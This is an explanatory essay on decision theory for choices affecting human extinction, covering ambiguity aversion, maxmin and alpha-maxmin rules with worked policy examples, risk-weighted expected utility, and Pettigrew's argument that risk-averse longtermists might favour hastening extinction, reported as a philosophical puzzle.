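# Ambiguity Aversion and Worst Cases in Decisions about Human Extinction

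## Risk, ambiguity and ranges of expected value

Some choices change how likely humanity is to die out, such as how much a government spends on watching for asteroids or whether it licenses an experiment that could create a dangerous virus. The standard method in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get an option's expected value. But nobody has a probability for human extinction that most informed people accept. One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Each option then has a range of expected values, and the chooser needs a further rule for comparing ranges. Many of these rules use only the ends of the range, so a single very pessimistic assumption can strongly influence the decision and sometimes determine it.

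### From one probability to many

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains expected value with a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 if the weather turns out cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities of cold, warm and hot weather are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the expected value of the trip is

(0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4.

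The trip's expected value of 4 is a score for comparing it with other ways of spending the day, though the trip isn't worth exactly 4 in any kind of weather. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest score.

Now suppose two forecasters disagree, and the traveller has no good reason to trust one over the other or to average their forecasts. One forecast puts cold, warm and hot at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives the trip an expected value of 4.7. The other puts them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 3.3. Buchak lets the traveller keep both forecasts and every mixture of the two. These form the traveller's set of probabilities, which contains every probability function that the evidence leaves open. Each function gives the trip one expected value, and these values range from 3.3 (the lower expected value) to 4.7 (the upper expected value).

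Philosophers also call such a set a "representor" or a "credal set". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and who together represent one person's mind. The comparison is helpful because each member assigns a probability to every outcome, so a member who thinks hot weather is more likely must think some other weather is less likely. A list of separate probability ranges, one for each kind of weather, leaves out that connection.

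The width of the range of expected values depends on the option as well as on the set of probabilities. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. A bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value between 1.12 and 2.80. A bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails ranges only from 2.28 to 2.70, and a certain payment of 2.35 has no range. Among the options in the example, a bet that pays 4 on tails is best if the chance of heads is below 2/5, the 3-or-2 bet is best between 2/5 and 2/3, and the bet on heads is best above that. Someone who assumes 30% "for the sake of argument" has therefore chosen the bet on tails, and someone who assumes 50% has chosen the 3-or-2 bet, though neither has evidence for the number.

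### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg popularized the question of whether people treat known and unknown chances alike. In his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, he asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the reader has to choose between bets that pay $100 or nothing.

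| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 | $33.33 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $66.67 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 to $100 |
| IV | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 | $66.67 |

The reader chooses between I and II, and then between III and IV. People very often choose I over II and IV over III. Each choice looks sensible alone, but no single assignment of probabilities supports both. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Someone who goes by expected value prefers I to II only if they believe that *r* > *b*, and IV to III only if they believe that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*. Subtracting *y* from both sides of the second inequality gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because all four bets have the same two payoffs.

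The pair of choices violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which an event should not affect the choice between two options if both give the same result in that event. If the ball is yellow, I and II both pay nothing, and III and IV both pay $100. Yellow should therefore not affect either choice, which leaves the same choice between red and black in both cases. When Ellsberg tried the bets on colleagues, Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to Savage's axioms, or said they would. Others violated the axioms and stood by their choices after reflection. Ellsberg reports that this group included Savage himself when last tested.

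Ellsberg readily admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. Experimenters have since found the pattern many times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as robust though by no means universal. The encyclopedia lists *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, among the experiments that suggest ambiguity aversion is rarer than economists tend to assume. It also reports Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's view that the pattern is a habit carried over from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet has probably rigged the odds.

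On the more usual reading, people dislike not knowing the chance. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out that the chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, a range with a midpoint of 1/3, and that nothing in the set-up favours yellow over black. People still prefer the known 1/3. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Other things equal, an ambiguity-averse person prefers options whose expected value varies less across the set. A person who is indifferent within both pairs is ambiguity neutral, and one who prefers II and III is ambiguity loving.

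One simple way to arrive at the common choices is to compare the bets' lower expected values, as the maxmin rule does, since $33.33 is more than $0 and $66.67 is more than $33.33. Comparing their worst payoffs would not work because, as Ellsberg noticed, all four bets can pay nothing, so a person who looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent among them. The common choices show caution about the least favourable probabilities rather than the least favourable outcome.

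Risk aversion is separate from ambiguity aversion, and it arises even when a person knows every probability. In Buchak's example, a person prefers 50 units of some good to an even chance of 25 or 75, although the expected amount is the same. The person may value each further unit less than the one before, or may give bad results more weight than their probabilities warrant.

A person can be ambiguity averse without being risk averse. One example is a gambler who will take an even chance of $25 or $75 as readily as $50 in cash, but who refuses to bet on black in Ellsberg's urn when a bet on red is available. A saver who always takes the $50 but is indifferent between red and black has the opposite combination. The saver has no reason to favour black over yellow, and so gives each a chance of 1/3, the same as red. Risk aversion cannot explain the gambler's refusal, because when every bet pays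 either $100 or nothing and the chances are known, people want the bet with the better chance of $100 however risk averse they are. Buchak accordingly treats the two attitudes as "conceptually independent" and allows a person to hold any combination of them.

Ambiguity aversion can also affect choices one person makes for another. Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, describes a patient, Ann, who will go blind without treatment. An established treatment cures half of such patients. A new one will either cure her or do nothing, and nobody has any estimate of its chances. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, whose theory Jabarian criticises, hold that the new treatment's uncertainty is itself a burden on Ann and counts against giving it to her. Jabarian adds that decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person may be ambiguity averse at all.

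### Why the chance of extinction may be a range

Ann's doctor could wait for trials of the new treatment, but nobody can run trials of human extinction. It has never happened and can happen only once, and using the records of other species requires a judgement about how closely humans resemble them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a discussion of how officials should respond to warnings of disaster, treats this as an extreme case of a common difficulty. It says that probabilities in risk management are often "imprecise, contested" and come from the qualitative judgement of experts. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to support their warning.

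Experts on extinction also disagree, and discussion does not seem to bring them much closer together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists on particular threats and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated various risks to humanity. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants had four months of discussion and a reward for sharing their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

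The disagreement alone does not establish that the right set of probabilities runs from 1% to 6%. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, so the disagreement may have persisted only because some of them were stubborn. The medians also leave out any spread within each group. Disagreement gives an onlooker reason to adopt a set of probabilities only if the onlooker has no good reason to discard one of the figures or to take a weighted average. That condition is at least plausible for extinction, because forecasters have no track record on the question itself. Ellsberg's account of ambiguity also covers this situation, since he held that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict or their reliability is in doubt.

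Careful calculation does not always remove the difficulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The theory might be wrong, or the model, or the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

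In an invented example, a physicist calculates that an experiment has one chance in a billion of destroying the Earth, and arguments of this kind contain a serious flaw one time in a thousand. If the argument is flawed, the calculation gives no guidance, and the chance of disaster might be anywhere from close to zero to one in a hundred. The overall chance then lies between about one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand, and almost all of the upper figure comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

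Many theorists reject sets of probabilities and hold that a rational person should settle on one number. Ellsberg traces this view to Savage and to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that the bets people are willing to make reveal their degrees of belief. If a person's choices obey Savage's axioms, the person acts as though every event had a definite probability, and uncertainty about extinction is then the same kind of uncertainty as that about a die roll. In the literature on existential risk, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) appeals to this view in arguing that even a contested philosophical premise about machine intelligence should receive a probability.

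Both camps agree that real people seldom have precise probabilities for such things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about why. Defenders of a single probability say the reason is that people have a limited ability to calculate and introspect. Defenders of sets of probabilities think that even a perfect reasoner would have no single probability if the evidence were poor. In their view, beliefs should be no more "definitive or unambiguous" than the evidence for them, a phrase *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) quotes from the philosopher James Joyce.

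### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the scale of value

Some of the apparent disagreement about extinction comes from people answering different questions. Human extinction means that no human beings are left. Existential catastrophe is broader. It includes extinction and any event that leaves survivors but permanently and drastically reduces what humanity can become, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Writers often conflate the two. The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, or about 17%, as the probability of extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating the probability of existential catastrophe. It also reports an estimate of 5% from the forecasting site Metaculus, as of March 2026, for extinction or something close to it. Part of the gap between 5% and 17% therefore comes from the difference in definitions,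 not from ambiguity.

Calculating expected values also requires assigning each outcome a number. It is convenient to give extinction the value 0 and survival the value 100, so that an option's expected value equals its percentage chance of survival. If the evidence allows any chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.99, the option's expected value ranges from 85 to 99. The zero and the unit are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale, and a value of 0 does not imply that extinction would be a matter of indifference. As long as both outcomes have fixed values, moving the zero or changing the unit never alters which option has the higher expected value. But when the value of survival is itself uncertain, fixing extinction at 0 affects the width of each option's range.

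The value of survival may well be uncertain too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone agrees on a 0.9 chance of survival, but that survival could reasonably be worth anything from 50 to 200, depending on how long the future lasts, how good it is and how much future people count. The option's expected value then ranges from 45 to 180, even though its probabilities are precise. Better astronomy or virology would not narrow that range, since part of the dispute is about ethics.

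A range of expected values can also be misleadingly narrow if there are outcomes that nobody has thought of. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, the economist George Shackle held that outside gambling, people often don't know "the very set of alternatives that might occur", let alone how likely each one is. Ellsberg's readers, by contrast, knew that the ball would be red, black or yellow. When an outcome is missing from the list, the lower and upper expected values are calculated as though it could not happen.

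## How the worst assumption can settle the choice

Imagine a government choosing between two policies, Hold and Change. Under Hold, it keeps its present defences against some threat to humanity, which experts understand well and agree give a survival chance of exactly 0.80. Under Change, it replaces them with a new system, and the evidence is consistent with any survival chance from 0.70 to 0.96. These numbers are invented, and much lower than most forecasts, to keep the arithmetic simple. If extinction is worth 0 and survival is worth 100, Hold has an expected value of 80 and Change has one between 70 and 96. Change is better if its survival chance is above 0.80 and worse if it is below, so the government can't choose by expected value alone.

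### The maxmin rule

Someone who follows the maxmin rule picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Hold's lowest expected value is 80 and Change's is 70, so a government following the rule keeps its present defences. Change's higher survival chance of 0.96 doesn't affect the choice, and the government would still pick Hold if that chance were 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989). They started from a person's preferences, rather than from a set of probabilities, and worked out what conditions those preferences must meet for the person to count as choosing by maxmin. Four of their six axioms are common to most theories of choice. The person can compare any two options, and these comparisons are transitive. The person never prefers one option to another if it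 does no better under any circumstances. No option is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, and the person prefers some options to others.

The other two axioms concern mixtures, in which a possibly biased coin toss decides which of two options you get. On the standard theory, if you prefer one option to another, you should keep that preference after mixing both with any third option in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is constant, meaning it gives the same result whatever happens. They call this weaker requirement certainty-independence.

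They weakened the standard axiom because a third option that isn't constant can act as a hedge. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, show this with a version of Ellsberg's urn. A person prefers a bet on red, which has a known 1/3 chance of winning, to a bet on black. If each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow, the black and yellow mixture has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. The red and yellow mixture's chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. The person may now prefer the mixture that includes black, which violates the standard axiom but is consistent with certainty-independence.

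Under the last axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, red or black in unknown proportion, and the person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour hedges between the bets, since it gives exactly a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A maxmin chooser with no information about the urn strictly prefers the coin toss to either bet.

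Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as though they had one particular set of probabilities and ranked options by their lowest expected value across that set. The theorem derives the set from the person's choices, not from the evidence. A government could satisfy every axiom while acting as though the chance of survival under Change lay between 0.75 and 0.96, and a less worried government could narrow the range further. To conclude that the government must take 0.70 seriously, we must also assume that its set should contain every probability function the evidence leaves open. Most of the difficulties with extreme members of the set come from combining the maxmin rule with that assumption.

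Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect their result to the statistician Abraham Wald's older minimax rule, which he thought reasonable when an experimenter has no prior probabilities or doesn't know them. Troffaes compares the maxmin chooser to someone playing a game against nature, where nature picks whichever member of the set is worst for the option chosen.

### Why only extreme members matter

Nature's choice in that game is always a member at the edge of the set, because expected value is linear in the probabilities. Take the coin from Troffaes's example, whose chance of heads, *p*, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. If a bet pays *h* on heads and *t* on tails, its expected value is

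*t* + *p*(*h* − *t*).

This is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and over any interval a straight line reaches its lowest value at an end. So it is enough to check 0.28 and 0.70. The 3-or-2 bet is lowest when the chance of heads is 0.28, and the bet that pays 4 on tails is lowest, at 1.20, when the chance of heads is 0.70.

With three possible outcomes, the set of probabilities may be a triangle or some other polygon instead of an interval. Expected value is then a tilted plane over the polygon, and its lowest point is at a corner. Larger problems work the same way. If there are finitely many outcomes and constraints on the probabilities, a computer can find the minimum by linear programming, a routine method for such problems.

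Members in the middle of the set therefore have no influence on a maxmin chooser. If a thousand more experts studied Change and all put its survival chance between 0.75 and 0.95, its lower expected value would still be 70 as long as the chooser kept the member at 0.70. The number of experts who hold a view does not matter, and the quality of their evidence matters only if it gives the chooser grounds to drop a member.

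The worst-case probability can also differ from one option to the next. A maxmin chooser treats heads as 28% likely when assessing one of Troffaes's bets and as 70% likely when assessing another, so following the rule is not the same as acting on a single pessimistic belief about the coin. Troffaes's maxmin chooser takes the certain payment of 2.35, even though some other option has a higher expected value at every chance of heads in the range.

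### Weighing the best against the worst

Maxmin leaves out the upper expected value. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. He had in mind people with too little evidence to assign probabilities, so his best and worst cases were outcomes. Later theorists applied his idea to expected values across a set of probabilities. In their version, the α-maxmin rule, an option's score is α times its upper expected value plus (1 − α) times its lower expected value.

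Hurwicz argued for ignoring everything between the best case and the worst. Kenneth Arrow later helped him refine the argument, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof. Suppose there are three hypotheses about a threat, and nobody can say how likely any of them is. One defence works under the second and third hypotheses, so its results are (0, 100, 100). Another works only under the first, so its results are (100, 0, 0). Each defence has the same result under the second hypothesis as under the third, so it should be harmless to merge those two. The results become (0, 100) and (100, 0). These are the same results in a different order, and a person who knows nothing about the hypotheses has no reason to care about the order. The person must therefore be indifferent between the two defences, even though the first works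 under two of the original hypotheses and the second under only one.

By the same reasoning about order, (100, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 100). A defence with results (0, 60, 100) is at least as good as (0, 0, 100) under every hypothesis and no better than (0, 100, 100) under any. Since the person is indifferent between (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 100), this defence must be as good as either, and its middle result of 60 makes no difference.

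Each step seems reasonable, but the conclusion is hard to accept. The person must be indifferent between (0, 100, 100) and (0, 0, 100), even though the first is better under the second hypothesis and the same under the others. If we also require that such an improvement makes an option better, the axioms contradict each other. A government that treats the members of its set as possibilities it can't rank at all has the same reason as Hurwicz to ignore the middle ones, and it faces the same problem.

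Ghirardato and colleagues derived the α-maxmin rule from axioms. They kept all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion, and added that a person is indifferent between any two options with the same range of expected values. They proved that the person must give the worst value the same weight for every option. Maxmin is the special case in which all the weight is on the worst value, and it is the most ambiguity-averse attitude for a given set. In their paper α is the weight on the worst value, so their α is 1 minus the α used here.

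Whether the government chooses Hold or Change now depends on α. To see how, write *M* for the midpoint of an option's range and *S* for its half-width, the distance from the midpoint to either end. The upper expected value is *M* + *S* and the lower is *M* − *S*, so the score is

α(*M* + *S*) + (1 − α)(*M* − *S*) = *M* + (2α − 1)*S*.

When α is 0.5, the second term disappears, so the person ranks options by their midpoints and is ambiguity neutral about Ellsberg's bets. When α is below 0.5, the person subtracts an amount proportional to the width from the midpoint, and when α is above 0.5, they add one.

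Now compare a wider option with a narrower one. Let Δ*M* be the wider option's midpoint minus the narrower option's, and Δ*S* the same difference for their half-widths. The wider option has the higher score when Δ*M* + (2α − 1)Δ*S* is more than zero, and rearranging gives

α > ½(1 − Δ*M*/Δ*S*).

Change has a midpoint of 83 and a half-width of 13, while Hold has a midpoint of 80 and a half-width of 0. The threshold is ½(1 − 3/13), or about 0.385.

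This makes the complaint that a government is "excessively ambiguity-averse" precise. A mildly averse government, with α at 0.45, gives Change a score of 81.7 and adopts it. A government chooses Hold only if it puts more than about 61.5% of the weight on the worst value. Anyone who calls that choice excessively averse has to defend the claim that an α this high is unreasonable. The formula gives the threshold in a given case, but not which side of it a reasonable person should be on.

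For some pairs of options the threshold is below 0 or above 1. One option then has both the better worst case and the better best case, so everyone who uses the rule prefers it. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, study people who express a preference only in cases like these. Such a person can't rank Hold against Change, because Hold has the better worst case and Change the better best case. Bardier and colleagues show that if such a person has to choose anyway, and the choices satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as though by α-maxmin.

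### One more pessimistic assumption

Suppose an analyst now proposes a model in which the new system has a hidden flaw, and Change gives a survival chance of only 0.50. Hardly anyone believes the model, but nobody can rule it out, so the government adds it to the set. The model doesn't affect Hold's score, which is still 80.

Change's range now runs from 50 to 96, with a half-width of 23 and a midpoint of 73, which is 7 below Hold's. The threshold therefore becomes ½(1 + 7/23), or about 0.652. An ambiguity-neutral government, with α at 0.5, would have scored Change at 83 before it heard about the model and scores it at 73 afterwards. It therefore switches to Hold, as does every government with α between 0.385 and 0.652.

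The size of this effect does not depend on how plausible the model is, because a probability function is either in the set or out of it, and the α-maxmin rule does not use information about how credible each member is. Someone who instead started with a single survival chance of 0.83 for Change and averaged in the new model would switch to Hold only if they gave the model a weight above 1/11, about 9%. Rules that take credibility into account are less affected by a new member.

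The threshold depends on how pessimistic the new member is:

| Lowest survival chance for Change | Change wins if α is above |
|---|---|
| 0.70 (the original set) | 0.385 |
| 0.64 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.652 |
| 0.20 | 0.789 |
| 0 | 0.833 |

A person with α above 0.833 would choose Change however bad it looked under the new model, so the worst assumption does not settle the choice for everyone. But only someone strongly attracted to ambiguity has an α that high.

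A new optimistic model has much less effect. At most, it could raise Change's best survival chance from 0.96 to 1, which would lower the threshold from 0.385 to 0.333. This imbalance comes from the survival chances in the set, not from the rule. They are already high, so an extreme assumption can lower them far more than it can raise them. If humanity were almost certain to die out, the most optimistic assumptions would have the greater effect.

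Under maxmin, adding optimistic assumptions has no effect. Curello and Sinander (2020) prove a general version of this in *The preference lattice*. For each preference in a group, they consider the guaranteed payment that is equal in value to a given option. A maxmin chooser values the option at the lowest of these payments. They show that the resulting preference is the least ambiguity-averse one that is at least as averse as every preference in the group. Adding preferences to the group can therefore make the maxmin chooser more cautious, but never less.

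"More ambiguity-averse" here describes how a person chooses between sure and uncertain things. Ghirardato and colleagues divide that behaviour into the ambiguity a person perceives, which the set represents, and the person's attitude to it, which α represents. On their account, a government that adds the model with the hidden flaw to the set perceives more ambiguity than before but keeps the same attitude to it.

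The division matters when people argue about a decision. A government with α at 0.3 and the original set chooses Hold. A government with α at 0.6 is mildly attracted to ambiguity, but it also chooses Hold if it has added the new model to its set. An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell the two governments apart. Accusing the second government of excessive ambiguity aversion would be a mistake, because any disagreement with it should be about whether the new model belongs in the set.

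### How the stakes widen the range

Doubling the value of survival doubles both Δ*M* and Δ*S*, so it doesn't affect the choice between Hold and Change. This no longer holds when options also bring ordinary benefits that don't grow with the value of survival.

Suppose a government is considering a research programme that is certain to produce benefits worth as much as saving a million lives. Humanity's chance of survival is known precisely without the programme, but the programme might raise or lower it by up to 0.1 percentage points, and the evidence doesn't show which. If we measure value in millions of lives and count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, survival is worth 8,000, and a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of survival is worth 8. Compared with doing nothing, the programme's expected value ranges from −7 to +9. The midpoint is 1, the half-width is 8, and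 the threshold for α is ½(1 − 1/8), about 0.44.

Now suppose the government also counts future people, and survival is worth a hundred times as much. The benefits of the programme are the same as before, but its expected value now ranges from −799 to +801, and the threshold rises to just over 0.499. A government with α at 0.49, which is nearly neutral, would have approved the programme when it counted only the living but now rejects it. The million lives have almost no effect on the decision. As the value of survival grows, the threshold approaches 0.5, and the decision depends increasingly on whether the government is slightly averse to ambiguity or slightly attracted to it.

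Attraction to ambiguity has equally extreme results. With α at 0.51, the government would approve the programme even if it caused 15 million deaths instead of bringing benefits.

A maxmin chooser reacts to a much smaller disagreement about extinction. When survival is worth 8,000, they will reject the programme if it lowers the chance of survival by more than 1 in 8,000 on even one member of their set. With future people included, a drop of more than 1 in 800,000 is enough. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction anywhere near that precisely. So if the alternative's survival chance is known, a maxmin chooser who admits every survival chance the evidence allows will reject almost any policy that could conceivably affect the chance of extinction.

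### When every option has the same worst case

In these examples one option had a known survival chance, and the extreme members lowered only its rival's expected value. Some hypotheses about extinction lower the expected value of every option. Suppose the government decides it can't rule out an unstoppable process, already under way, that will kill everyone. Under that member, Hold and Change both have an expected value of 0. Hold's range is now 0 to 80 and Change's is 0 to 96. A maxmin chooser compares only the minimums, which are both 0, and so is indifferent between the options whatever upper values the other members give them.

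Under a third policy, Feast, the government spends its whole defence budget on public celebrations. Humanity's chance of survival is then at most 0.10, but people enjoy the celebrations before any catastrophe, and that enjoyment is worth 0.01 on the scale where survival is worth 100. Feast's expected value therefore ranges from 0.01 to 10.01. Since its minimum of 0.01 is higher than the other policies' minimum of 0, the maxmin chooser picks Feast. The rule that earlier rejected policies over minute risks of extinction now leads the government to abandon its defences.

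The doomsday hypothesis can settle the choice even if it leaves humanity a small chance of survival. If that chance were one in 20,000 under Change, the policy's lower expected value would be 0.005, still less than the value of the celebrations. The problem can also arise without a hypothesis about a particular process. Troffaes notes that under complete ignorance, when the set contains every probability function, maxmin amounts to comparing the worst outcomes of the options. Every policy that could end in extinction then has a lower expected value of 0, apart from whatever people enjoy beforehand.

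Game theorists face a milder form of the same problem. In *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, Nehama (2016) describes two people who want to meet on a street with four possible meeting places. The first will go to one of the two ends, but the second doesn't know which. Wherever the second person goes, the worst outcome is that they fail to meet, so someone who considers only worst outcomes is indifferent among all four places, including the two in the middle, where a meeting is impossible. Nehama calls the worst-case rule "too coarse" for such games and proposes breaking ties by comparing the best outcomes, which leads the second person to choose one of the ends.

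Applying the same idea to expected values settles the choice between Hold and Change in favour of Change, which has the higher upper expected value. But the chooser still picks Feast, because its lower expected value exceeds the others' by 0.01. That leaves no tie to break, so the chooser never compares the best cases.

Another proposal is to break ties by comparing the second-worst cases, then the third-worst, and so on. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* sets out axioms for a rule of this kind, known as lexicographic maximin. Nehama objects that the rule's results can depend on how finely one divides the possibilities, even when the division doesn't affect what any action achieves. This rule too works only for exact ties. It is also hard to apply to a set that includes every mixture of its members, because the expected values then form a continuous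 range with no second-lowest value.

The α-maxmin rule rejects Feast more easily. Feast scores 0.01 + 10α and Change scores 96α, so Change wins as long as α is above roughly 0.0001. But the doomsday hypothesis still distorts the choice between Hold and Change. Without the hypothesis in the set, a government with α at 0.3 gives Hold 80 and Change 77.8, and chooses Hold. With it, the scores are 24 and 28.8, and the same government chooses Change. So does any other government with α above 0, because the two policies' lower values are now equal and only their upper values differ. The hypothesis contains no information about which policy protects people better, yet adding it makes a cautious government decide by the most optimistic assumption in the set.

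## Risk aversion and whether extinction is the worst outcome

Suppose the government knows every probability. Ambiguity then plays no part in its decision, but the government may still be averse to risk. Whether risk aversion makes it more eager to prevent extinction depends on whether anything worse than extinction could happen.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The best-known philosophical theory of risk aversion is the one Lara Buchak defended in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She calls it risk-weighted expected utility, where an outcome's utility is simply its value on some scale. Suppose an option's possible outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting at least *u*ᵢ. The option's score is then

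REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The chooser is certain to get at least *u*₁, so it counts in full. Each later term is a possible improvement, multiplied by the weight that the risk function *r* gives to the chance of getting it. The function rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, and if *r*(*p*) = *p*, the score is the ordinary expected value. A convenient choice is *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ. When *k* is above 1, the chooser is risk averse, because every improvement that isn't certain gets less weight than its probability.

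Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher, Sheila. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. Its risk-weighted score is 100 × (½)ᵏ, which falls below 49 once *k* exceeds about 1.03. The second reserve is worth about 35 certain species to her if *k* is 1.5, and 25 if *k* is 2.

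Buchak thinks there is a limit to how risk averse a reasonable person can be. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports that she allows people to care five times as much about the worse half of the consequences as about the better half, but considers this close to the limit. At that ratio, *r*(½) is 1/6 and *k* is about 2.6, so Sheila would value the second reserve at about 17 species.

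### When extinction is the worst outcome

If extinction (0) and survival (100) are the only possible outcomes, a policy with survival chance *p* scores 100*p*ᵏ. The score rises with *p* whatever *k* is, so two governments with different attitudes to risk will agree on which of two policies is better if the policies differ only in the chance of survival.

They may disagree about how much to give up for safety. Raising the chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 1 to the expected value, but it adds 1.81 to the score of a government with *k* at 2, so that government would give up nearly twice as much in guaranteed benefits. If survival were unlikely, risk aversion would have the opposite effect. Going from 0.20 to 0.21 would add only 0.41, because survival would then be a lucky result, and risk-averse people give those less weight. Most forecasters think humanity will probably survive this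 century, so risk aversion ordinarily strengthens the case for preventing extinction, as long as extinction is the worst possible outcome.

As *k* grows without limit, the weight on every uncertain improvement shrinks to zero and only the worst outcome counts. This rule is called maximin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects it as implausible in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He remarks that since nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, anyone who follows maximin should start partying as if there were no tomorrow, as under the Feast policy. But a government would have to be extremely risk-averse to prefer Feast. If the survival chance is known to be 0.80 under Hold and 0.10 under Feast, *k* must be above 41.

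### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew considers a future worse than extinction, in which humanity survives for a very long time in misery. His argument concerns longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make that future good. He grants longtermists a utilitarian measure of value, total human pleasure minus total human pain, and describes four possible futures.

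| Future | Utility | Present probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time live extremely well for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: as many people suffer for just as long | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of utility is a year of human life at the highest level of happiness. A donor can give money to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. The donor can also do nothing. When the probability of extinction changes, the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their current size.

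The Happy Future Fund is easily the best choice by expected value. A donation to it is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life. But if the donor is risk averse, with *k* at 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

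1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. In moral decisions, people should use their own probabilities and their own attitude to risk, if these are rational and reasonable, but they should measure outcomes by moral value.
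4. In our present situation, a moderately risk-averse person gets the highest score by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

It follows that moderately risk-averse people ought to support hastening extinction. A second argument extends this conclusion to everyone. In the third premise, it replaces the chooser's attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of all those the choice might affect, giving extra weight to the more cautious ones. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' theory of value or with their consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters morally. He doesn't say which conclusion is correct.

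### How much risk aversion the argument needs

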